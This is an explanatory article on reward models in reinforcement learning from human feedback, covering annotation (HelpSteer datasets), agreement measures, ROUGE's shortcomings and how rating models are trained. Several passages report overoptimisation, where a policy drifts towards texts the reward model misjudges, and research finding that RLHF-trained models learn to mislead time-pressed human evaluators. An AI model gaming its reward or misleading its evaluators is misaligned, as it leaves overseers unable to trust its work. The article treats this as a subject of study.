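# Reward models trained on human ratings of text, and their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback

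## What is a reward model, and why is one needed?

A reward model is a program, usually itself a language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number predicting how people would judge the response. Developers use reward models to train AI assistants on tasks where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. First, people read texts and rate how good or useful each one is. Developers then train the reward model on these ratings to predict how people would rate new texts. Finally, they train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

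The best-known early case is InstructGPT, an assistant that OpenAI built on its language model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to judge responses, fitted a reward model to their judgements and used it to train GPT-3. The contractors preferred the responses of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

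Developers still use reward models when answers can't be checked automatically. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, uses an existing public reward model rather than collecting new human labels. *RRC* (2026) trains its own reward models on 40,500 labelled examples and tests the assistants trained with them on open-ended chat.

### Texts and annotators

Here, a text is whatever a person reads and the reward model scores, such as an answer with its prompt, a summary with its source, a translation, or an essay. The text includes the prompt or source because an answer that suits one question may not answer another. An annotator is a person who reads a text and records a judgement of it, following written instructions. The judgement can be a rating, which is an absolute score for one text, or a comparison, which is a choice of the better of two texts.

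The annotators for InstructGPT gave each response an overall quality score from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it (such as whether it gave harmful advice or failed to follow the instruction), and then ranked all the responses to the same prompt. The reward model learned from the rankings. For the final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues defined "helpful" largely through examples. A helpful response should be clearly written, answer the question the user meant to ask even if the wording was off, not ramble, and not assume that "football" means the American game. For borderline responses, they told annotators to consider which one they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

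### Policies and rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token; the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. A language model therefore defines a probability distribution over all the responses it could give to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, such a rule for choosing what to do is called a policy, and in RLHF the policy is the language model being trained.

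In reinforcement learning, the policy acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions with high rewards more probable. In a video game, the reward can be the points scored. *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes the reward model as taking the place of the game by returning the reward, though developers must first train it on human preferences. His chapter *Reinforcement Learning* describes a training loop that often runs for thousands or millions of batches. In each one, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the policy's parameters slightly to favor responses with better scores.

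Developers usually train the policy to imitate human demonstrations first, then train a reward model, then use reinforcement learning (*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, 2025). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) explains a weakness of imitation, using summaries as the example. Imitation rewards the policy for matching the human text, without distinguishing important errors, such as an invented fact, from unimportant ones, such as a different synonym. It also pushes the policy to copy the bad examples along with the good ones. A reward can penalise important errors more than unimportant ones and score good text above bad, provided it tracks what people care about.

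### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Each round of training shifts the policy's probabilities away from those of the model it started as, called the reference policy. The usual measure of this shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over all possible responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, with each response weighted by its new probability.

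Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a short one and a long one, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training the policy gives the long one 0.9 and the short one 0.1. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37.

If training had moved the probabilities only to 0.6 and 0.4, the KL divergence would be about 0.02, and with no change it would be zero. Unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies, so swapping the old and new policies in the example gives 0.51 instead of 0.37. A real policy has too many possible responses to list, so developers estimate the average from the responses it generates.

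The policy's distance from its starting point matters because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of text. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted from the reward a penalty that grew with this distance. They wanted to keep the policy's summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, and to stop the policy from collapsing into a single way of writing.

### Why people cannot score every response

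Annotators could in principle supply the reward themselves, but they would have too many texts to judge and, more importantly, would have to judge them as the policy produced them during training. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries, and the training set alone took thousands of hours of annotators' time. Reinforcement learning then used far more judgements. According to OpenAI's September 2020 post about the same project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the policy wrote one million summaries during training and received a reward for each.

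At an assumed one minute per summary, reading a million summaries would take nearly 17,000 hours. For the roughly 80 contractors on that project, this is about five weeks of full-time work each, which is expensive but feasible. But the summaries can't all be scored at once, because the policy writes a batch, is updated using the scores, and only then writes the next batch. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 responses in batches of 512, or 500 rounds, and with human scoring every round would have to wait for people to finish reading. People would also have to repeat the scoring for every new run, since a different policy writes different responses and the old scores wouldn't apply to them.

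With a reward model, human ratings only have to be collected once. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, trained a single reward model and used it to train policies of three different sizes.

### Why a formula does not do the job

Some tasks need no human judgement because a program can check the result, for example by comparing a sum with the known answer or running code against its tests. Such a check is called a verifiable reward. Much of what people ask of an assistant can't be checked this way. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the customers' prompts that Ouyang and colleagues sorted by type, while classification and question answering, which are easier to score automatically, made up about 18%. A useful text has to be clear, accurate, complete and not too long, but these qualities conflict, and the right balance depends on who is asking and why.

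Researchers have tried scoring text with formulas, and summarisation best shows what went wrong. ROUGE, a family of word-overlap scores from the early 2000s, compares a summary with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts the single words they share, ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the count by the length of the reference (recall) tends to favour long summaries. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) points out that dividing by the length of the new summary (precision) favours short ones, even when they leave out relevant details. Researchers often report a score that combines the two.

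ROUGE-1 recall measures how many of the words in a reference summary, which someone has to write, also appear in the summary being scored. If the reference is "The council approved the new bridge on Monday", the false summary "The council rejected the new bridge on Monday" shares seven of its eight words and scores 0.88. The true summary "Councillors backed the crossing at the start of the week" shares only "the", twice, and scores 0.25. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) describes both faults. A summary that gives the same information in other words scores low, and the score cannot detect a factual error.

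The usual way to measure how badly this matters is with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means one score tends to fall as the other rises. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared ROUGE with human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, with five crowd workers rating each summary. The correlation was about 0.3, while a reward learned from the ratings themselves reached about 0.5. Around 60% of the summaries that ROUGE rated as good were not good by the crowd workers' standard.

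ROUGE is better at ranking whole summarisation systems, which is what researchers had mostly used it for. These rankings are fairly reliable when scores are averaged over many documents, but that averaging doesn't help in reinforcement learning, which needs a score for each summary.

Later work has not shown ROUGE to be reliable, though results vary. In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 automatic scores on seven datasets. ROUGE-L had a respectable correlation of 0.55 with human judgement on one set of news summaries. But on summaries of long scientific papers, BLEU, a related overlap score, had a correlation of −0.61 with accuracy, meaning that higher-scoring summaries tended to be less accurate. Stiennon and colleagues found a worse problem for anyone who wants to train with ROUGE. When they compared pairs of summaries from their ordinary models, ROUGE agreed with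 the annotators about 57% of the time. On pairs from their best model, which was trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, had already found that using ROUGE alone as the reward increased word overlap but made summaries less readable. They trained one model by imitation and another by reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L, then had five people rate summaries of 100 articles for readability on a scale from 1 to 10. The second model scored higher on ROUGE-1 (41.16 against 38.30, out of 100) but lower on readability (4.18 against 6.76). One of its summaries, about a motor race, scored 50 on ROUGE-1 despite ending in fragments such as "The race. To lead 2,000 laps." The imitation model's summary of the same article scored 41.58. A third model, trained on a mixture of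 imitation and ROUGE, was the most readable at 7.04, so ROUGE had some value when combined with imitation.

### Quality, rating and predicted rating

When a learned prediction of human judgement replaces the formula, three quantities are easy to confuse. True quality is how well the text serves its purpose, the rating is the score an annotator gives it, and the predicted rating is the reward model's output. The policy trains only on the predicted rating. Suppose an answer about medieval history is fluent but gets a key date wrong. A historian with time to check it would give it 2 out of 5. An annotator with three minutes gives it 4, and the reward model, trained on many fluent answers that received high marks, predicts 4.6.

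*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives the three quantities separate symbols: R* for what developers truly want, R-human for the judgement of people who are short of time, and R-train for the cheap automatic substitute used in training. R* can seldom be measured directly, so researchers approximate it with something too slow or expensive for training, such as several expert readers with no time limit.

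A rating may not match a text's quality because the annotator rushed or missed a subtle error, but the instructions can also be the cause. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when producing InstructGPT's training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A helpful answer with a doubtful claim could get a high rating under the first instructions and a low one under the second. The annotators also had to guess what the people who wrote the prompts wanted. OpenAI reports that in an earlier project, annotators often gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average, and that the quality of the trained models reflected this.

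A reward model's predicted ratings can differ from the ratings people would give, because it is trained on a modest number of judgements on a narrow range of texts. The policy can drift towards texts for which the predictions are poor, and the predicted reward may then keep rising while true quality falls. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this problem, which is called overoptimisation.

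In a programming experiment, Wen and colleagues measured true quality, human judgement and reward separately. A program's true quality was whether it passed every test for its problem, with an average of 34 tests per problem. For the human judgement, students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. There were too few of these judgements to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated how the students worked by rewarding a program if it passed the two simplest tests. This substitute reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between students. The students' verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with actual correctness.

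## What do annotators record about a text, and how far do they agree?

Companies that train assistants seldom publish how they collect human judgements. According to Lambert, the largest recent public datasets come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes one of these datasets in unusual detail and includes the annotators' instructions.

### How HelpSteer2 collected its ratings

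Over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, recruited about 1,000 annotators in the United States. The researchers removed prompts that contained code or were not in English, because they did not expect these annotators to be able to judge them. Each remaining prompt had two responses from different sources. Most of the responses came from NVIDIA's own models, and people wrote about 6%.

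Annotators read the two responses one after the other and scored each from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Correctness includes completeness, and coherence includes clarity. The complexity and verbosity scores describe the text without grading it. Complexity ranges from 0, for a response a child could read, to 4, for one an expert in the field could have written. Verbosity depends on what the prompt called for, so a bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question scores 0. Annotators also marked each response as safe or unsafe and ticked boxes for specific faults, such as missing key information.

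Helpfulness is the overall quality score. A response gets 4 if it is "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for", 2 if it is partly helpful but misses the user's overall goal in some way, and 0 if it misses the point entirely. In one worked example, the prompt includes a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, "Yes or No". The response "No" gets 4 for helpfulness. The response "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets 4 for correctness but only 3 for helpfulness, presumably because the user wanted one word. In another example, a response that blames eczema on a tainted soul gets 0 for correctness but still gets 1 for helpfulness.

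In practice, the annotators' helpfulness scores followed correctness closely, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation between helpfulness and verbosity was only 0.06.

At least three annotators rated each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more annotators rated it, so the average response had 3.41 annotators.

### Who supplies the labels

Wang and colleagues do not report the annotators' pay because Scale AI considers it commercially sensitive. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for human comparisons costs about $500,000 over roughly six weeks, and warns that teams usually have to discard much of the early data. At that price, crowd workers can judge everyday requests but not specialist ones.

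For specialist requests, developers need expert annotators. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for other languages. The project used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Such experts are scarce, and Lambert reports that buyers have to book work on mathematics or code weeks ahead.

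Volunteers cost far less. They built OpenAssistant, a multilingual dataset released in 2023, but quality control was limited. In the HelpSteer2 study, researchers trained the same language model as a reward model on different datasets and tested how often it gave the better of two responses the higher score. It did so 79.1% of the time when trained on OpenAssistant and 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so the labels may explain only part of the gap.

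Developers can also use an AI model as the annotator. UltraFeedback, another dataset from 2023, contains judgements by OpenAI's GPT-4. This avoids the contracts and the waiting, which Lambert says is why many teams new to RLHF choose AI feedback. But the judge's errors and preferences carry over into the labels. HelpSteer3-Preference notes that GPT-4 picked the better response 86.0% of the time on the same test, that it tends to prefer its own writing, and that OpenAI's terms limit commercial use of its labels. A stronger judge would be more accurate but could still have preferences that its users don't share.

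The cheapest labels are the reactions of ordinary users, such as star ratings, clicks, thumbs up or down, and votes on forums. Users give them without training or instructions, and often for reasons that have nothing to do with the text.

### Measuring agreement

If two annotators give nearly every response a 4, they will often agree even if neither reads the text. Researchers therefore compare the disagreement they observe with the amount they would expect by chance:

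agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The HelpSteer researchers use a version called quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa (κ), which measures disagreement by the square of the gap between two scores. A gap of 4 points therefore counts sixteen times as much as a gap of 1. Suppose two annotators rate five responses:

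| Response | Annotator A | Annotator B | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 0.8 |

The disagreement expected by chance is the average squared gap when each of A's five scores is paired with each of B's, even if the two scores are for different responses. Over these 25 pairs the average is 2.0, so κ = 1 − 0.8/2.0 = 0.6. Unweighted kappa, which counts only exact matches as agreement, would be about −0.05 here, slightly worse than chance, although the annotators never differ by more than a point.

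Krippendorff's alpha (α) has the same form but calculates chance from all the scores pooled together. It works with any number of annotators, even if each rated only some of the texts. When the gaps between scores are squared, α for the table is 0.64.

Wang and colleagues measured κ at three stages:

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Verbosity | Complexity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
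| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.342 | 0.293 | 0.169 |
| After clearer guidance and quality control | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.536 | 0.416 | 0.387 |
| After dropping disputed responses | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.548 | 0.427 | 0.428 |

The low κ values for coherence may reflect how closely the scores cluster rather than poor judgment by annotators. The average coherence score in the final data was 3.64 out of 4. When almost every response scores near the top, chance alone produces very little disagreement, so even small differences between annotators' scores lower κ.

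### What filtering removes

Clearer guidance probably explains part of the rise. During the project, the researchers and Scale AI decided how to treat edge cases, such as prompts with unclear instructions, and removed annotators who consistently disagreed with the others. But the researchers also kept only the three closest scores for each response, which raises κ even if the annotators' judgments are no more consistent.

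Suppose three people score a response 0, 3 and 4. Because the gap is large, two more people rate it and give 1 and 4. The dataset keeps only the three closest scores, 3, 4 and 4, so the response appears to be good, with little disagreement, and the two low scores are left out. Overall, the researchers and Scale AI excluded about half of the annotations they collected.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) shows that filtering can greatly raise measured agreement without any annotator changing a judgement. After rating two responses, annotators compared them on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero for a tie. Agreement on the raw comparisons, measured by κ, was 0.489. The researchers then kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three were more than 2 points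 apart, which raised κ to 0.843. Dropping the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

The researchers filtered out disputed pairs because, if the annotators split −1, −1 and 1, it is unclear which response a reward model should learn to prefer, and a wrong label could do harm. But the final κ measures agreement only on the judgements that were kept, so it does not show how often two people would agree about a new pair. The filtered data also gives a reward model no examples of pairs that divided their readers. HelpSteer3-Preference dropped disputed pairs without distinguishing between two very different reasons for doing so, that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something important.

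Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) restored the discarded HelpSteer2 ratings in *Diverging Preferences*. They measured each annotator's preference as the difference between the helpfulness scores that annotator gave the two responses in a pair. Agreement on these preferences was 0.389. On 24% of the pairs, annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one preferred a response by 2 points or more.

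### 148,000 star ratings that did not help

A large number of ratings does not make up for ratings that measure the wrong thing. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues studied machine translations of eBay product titles. They collected 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles from shoppers, who could give a Spanish translation one to five stars but had no instructions on what the stars meant.

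Three bilingual experts then rated 1,000 of the translations. Their average scores had almost no correlation with the shoppers' scores (−0.05). For one packet of bean seeds, the shoppers' average was 1.0 and the experts' was 4.66. Shoppers may have been rating the photograph, the product or their experience of buying it. But the experts also agreed little with one another, even with written instructions. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was only 0.12. Product titles are mostly strings of keywords, which makes it hard to say what a good translation is.

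The researchers used the star ratings as a reward for training a translation system. Its BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a human translation, fell from 28.38 to 28.19 out of 100. Training with randomised ratings also gave 28.19, so the real ratings worked no better than random ones. A model trained to predict the star ratings also did poorly, and its predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with the real ratings.

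Training the system to imitate only the five-star translations worked much better, with a BLEU score of 34.35, but the stars contributed almost nothing to the improvement. Imitating a random selection of the same size gave 34.16, and imitating all of the translations gave 34.47. The system improved because it saw product titles, which were missing from its original training data.

Shoppers' searches on the same site did help. Unlike star ratings, which can be about anything on the page, searches show what the shopper wants. When a shopper typed a search in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers rewarded words in the title that matched the search. The resulting system's titles contained more of the shoppers' search words than those from the system trained by imitation alone (68% against 63%), and the BLEU score was about the same.

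Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, later suggested other signals that don't interrupt the user. Editing a text counts against it, while copying or sharing it unchanged counts in its favour. They also cite another translation study, in which a few hundred ratings on a five-point scale were enough to improve a system significantly.

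### Telling noise from taste

Some disagreement is noise, such as when a tired annotator misreads a response. Averaging ratings from more people reduces its effect. Other disagreement arises because people want different things, and adding more annotators doesn't remove it.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, a set of 10,000 comparisons with four annotators each. Three of the researchers read 50 disputed pairs from each dataset and noted every likely cause. In HelpSteer2, they cited differences in length for 44% of the pairs, formatting for 32%, errors in the responses for 24%, and a prompt with more than one sensible reading for 22%. In one case, the user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a database program). One response described itself as a reliable server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.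 The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes.

That conclusion depends on the researchers' reading of each pair. A plausible reason for preferring the shorter answer does not show that the annotator would prefer it again next week. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people gave answers without holding any opinion, or formed one on the spot. It proposes testing whether the same annotator gives the same answer when the question is repeated later or reworded. For 18.6% of prompts in two existing datasets, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. The inconsistent ratings had therefore pushed the results in a particular direction rather than cancelling out.

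Testing annotators for consistency does not show whether they understand a question in the same way. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, so they can disagree even if each is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend rewriting the instructions in such cases. If annotators understand the question in the same way and still disagree, a developer has to decide whose preference the assistant should follow.

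Some researchers define real disagreement more narrowly. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a method that filters out logically inconsistent labels as errors but keeps differences of degree, such as when one annotator labels two responses "good" and "normal" and another labels them "good" and "bad". This definition covers annotators who rank the responses in the same order, but not those who prefer opposite ones.

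### What an average hides

A response that every reader rates 3 out of 5 has an average rating of 3, and so does one that half the readers rate 1 and the other half rate 5. A reward model trained to predict the average would give both responses the same score.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college in the United States. Low-income students need to hear about the Pell Grant, a form of government aid, while wealthier students would prefer that the chatbot use the space for something else. Suppose three quarters of the students are wealthier. They rate an answer that mentions the grant 4 and an answer without it 5, while low-income students rate the same answers 5 and 1. The average ratings are close, at 4.25 with the grant and 4.0 without it, even though low-income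 students gave one answer the best score and the other the worst.

Comparisons would reverse the result, since three out of four students prefer the answer without the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. With enough data, a model fitted to ratings by least squares learns the average rating, while the standard method for comparisons ranks texts by how often people prefer them to the alternatives. This second rule, known in voting as the Borda count, takes little account of how strongly people feel. The average gives more influence to people with extreme preferences, so it isn't always the safer choice.

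The students' income is an example of what the researchers call hidden context, meaning anything that affects the judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. The annotators' instructions can be hidden context too. In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The researchers trained models that predict a range of possible scores for each response. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they combined the two.

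Ratings also differ between groups of people, though group membership explains only part of the disagreement. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts related to gender. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did. But within groups defined by gender, ethnicity or politics, α for toxicity ratings was only between 0.33 and 0.44. A separate reward model for each group would still average over a great deal of disagreement within the group.

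In the same study, assistants trained on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than assistants trained on the majority's verdict. Keeping every rating also provides more training examples, which could account for some of the gain.

In a smaller study, *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether picking one winner throws away other good answers. One motivating example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They showed 20 Malaysians three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting responses at random at that rate would produce the same result for about 80% of prompts.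 The participants' written reasons are better evidence that some of the rejected answers made sense locally.

A reward model can predict how annotators' ratings will be distributed, rather than a single average or majority rating. Zhang and colleagues trained one to give a probability for each of the five possible helpfulness scores. They tested how well different models could distinguish pairs of responses on which annotators disagreed from pairs on which they agreed, using a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.48 and 0.49 on HelpSteer2, even when their training data included every annotator's rating. The model that predicted the distribution scored 0.65, but it was slightly worse at predicting which response people preferred, at 65.9% against 68.3% for the best ordinary model. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor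 Guidance* (2026) continues this work with four datasets that record annotators' disagreement, including HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3.

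## How is a model trained to predict the ratings?

A few thousand ratings are not nearly enough to teach a program English or general knowledge. Developers therefore start with a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and change its last step so that it produces a rating instead of a word.

### Replacing the output layer

For each token in a text, a language model computes a list of numbers called the hidden state. In Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, the list has 4,096 numbers. The output layer normally turns the hidden state into a score for every token that could come next. To build a rating model, developers replace this layer with a linear layer, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the predicted rating.

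The linear layer uses the hidden state of the last token, because in these models a token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, and so only the last one can reflect the whole response. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that predictions improve if a special token marks the end of the text. It suggests that this is partly because one or two extra words can reverse a statement's meaning, and partly because without the marker the model has to score a text that may not be finished.

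Developers can train the whole language model along with the new linear layer, as Wang and colleagues did with HelpSteer2. They made two passes through about 10,000 pairs of responses. On RewardBench, a widely used test of response pairs, their larger, 340-billion-parameter model gave the better response the higher score 92.0% of the time. Developers can also leave the language model unchanged, store its hidden states and fit only the linear layer. This requires less computation, and an ordinary computer processor can do the fitting.

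### One update by hand

The usual measure of error is the mean squared error:

loss = average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²

For simplicity, suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, 1 and 2, and both weights are 1.0. The model then predicts a rating of 1 × 1.0 + 2 × 1.0 = 3.0. If three annotators rate the response 3, 4 and 4, the squared errors are 0, 1 and 1, and the loss is their mean, 0.67.

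The training algorithm first works out how the loss changes as the prediction rises. This rate, called the gradient, is twice the average error: 2 × (3.0 − 3.67) ≈ −1.33. It is negative, so a higher prediction would reduce the loss. The gradient for each weight is −1.33 times the hidden-state number that the weight multiplies, which gives −1.33 and −2.67. The algorithm then moves each weight in the opposite direction by a small fraction of its gradient, called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05:

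first weight: 1.0 + 0.05 × 1.33 ≈ 1.07

second weight: 1.0 + 0.05 × 2.67 ≈ 1.13

The new prediction is about 3.33, and the loss falls from 0.67 to 0.33. More updates would bring the prediction to 3.67, the average of the three ratings. The loss would then be 0.22 and could not go lower, because no single number matches both a 3 and a 4.

In practice, training averages the gradients over a batch of responses. HelpSteer2 used batches of 128. If developers are training the whole model, the algorithm also carries the calculation back through the earlier layers, so the hidden states change as well as the weights.

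### Combining several attributes

A model trained on a single overall score may learn the wrong cue, for example that longer responses are better. For the first version of their dataset, *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) therefore collected separate ratings of five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The last four together accounted for 73% of the variation in helpfulness. To predict all five, the linear layer needs one set of weights for each attribute, and the loss adds up the squared errors.

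Reinforcement learning needs one number, so developers have to combine the predictions. The simplest way is a weighted sum. For their largest HelpSteer2 model, Wang and colleagues used weights of 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.74 for correctness, 0.46 for coherence, 0.47 for complexity and −0.33 for verbosity. A response with predicted scores of 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2 gets

0.3 × 3 + 0.74 × 3 + 0.46 × 4 + 0.47 × 2 − 0.33 × 2 = 5.24.

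If its verbosity were 3 instead of 2, it would get 4.91. The researchers chose these weights by searching for the best score on RewardBench, the same test they used to report their results, so the reported score somewhat overstates how good the model is. The weights mattered little, since using the helpfulness prediction alone lowered the RewardBench score by only 1.0%.

Fixed weights treat every prompt alike, although safety matters far more for a question about explosives than for one about algebra. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model whose weights depend on the prompt. It predicts 19 attributes, including truthfulness, safety and code readability, taken from eight datasets. A small gating network takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt and produces 19 nonnegative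 weights that add up to 1.

The researchers first fitted ArmoRM's linear layer to the ratings, leaving the language model unchanged. They then froze the linear layer too and trained the gating network on comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss, which pushes the preferred response's score above the other's.

Scores for most of the 19 attributes rose with verbosity, and the network couldn't subtract the verbosity score because its gating weights can't be negative. The researchers therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute's score, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity over a reference dataset.

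This design lets a developer see where a reward comes from, such as whether most of a response's score is due to its length. The evidence that the design also makes the reward more accurate is weaker. On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry reward model it was built on. But ArmoRM also used more data, so the gain may not come from the gating network. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models on five newer tests, where ArmoRM averages 62.3 and the Bradley-Terry model averages 64.3.

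### Why a five-point scale is not a ruler

Squared error treats the step from 3 to 4 as the same size as the step from 0 to 1. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees equal psychological distances between neighbouring answers. For example, an annotator might give a 3 to any decent response and save 4 for the rare one with no faults.

When the steps on a rating scale represent unequal differences in quality, two responses with the same average rating can differ in average quality. Suppose two annotators rate one response 3 and 3, and another 2 and 4. If the step from 3 to 4 represents twice as much quality as the step from 2 to 3, the second response is better on average, but a model trained with squared error would learn to give both their average rating, 3.

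The ordered-logit model uses only the order of the ratings. A version of it dates from 1980, according to *Cumulative link models for deep ordinal classification* (2019). In the form that Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, set out, the language model gives each text a score s, which can be any number. Thresholds divide the line of possible scores into one interval per rating, so a scale from 0 to 4 needs four thresholds. The probability that an annotator gives a rating of k or lower is

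P(rating ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(threshold k − s)),

where threshold k is the boundary between ratings k and k + 1. Subtracting neighbouring probabilities gives the chance of each rating. Suppose the thresholds are −2, −1, 0 and 2, and a response has a score of 1:

| Rating | Probability of this rating or lower | Probability of this rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
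| 3 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

The interval for a rating of 3 runs from 0 to 2, so it is twice as wide as the interval for a rating of 2. The training algorithm adjusts the thresholds along with the rest of the model, so nobody has to choose these widths.

The loss for each rating is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. For the ratings 3, 4 and 4 from the earlier example, the average loss is 1.13. Raising the score from 1 to 1.5 makes a rating of 4 more likely and lowers the average loss to 0.92.

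Developers can use s as the reward. They could also use the average predicted rating (2.83 in the table), but that would again assume that the steps between ratings are equal.

### Predicting the spread of ratings

The ordered-logit model gives a probability for every rating, but it computes these probabilities from only one number per response and a set of thresholds that all responses share. It therefore cannot predict that annotators will split between 0 and 4 on one response and agree on 2 for another.

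More flexible models predict the spread separately for each text. Some give a probability for each rating, like the model that Zhang and colleagues tested on disputed HelpSteer2 pairs. This can also be a good way to predict how much annotators will disagree. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) compares models trained on the full distribution of ratings with models trained directly on the variance, a measure of spread. Some of the models trained on the full distribution often predicted the annotators' variance better, though the correlations were moderate (about 0.3 to 0.45).

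Another method, quantile regression, predicts the values below which given shares of the ratings fall. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, applied it to ArmoRM's 19 attributes, predicting 19 quantiles for each, from the 5th percentile to the 95th. The loss weights overestimates and underestimates differently. For the 25th percentile, it is 0.75 for every point the prediction is above a rating and 0.25 for every point it is below.

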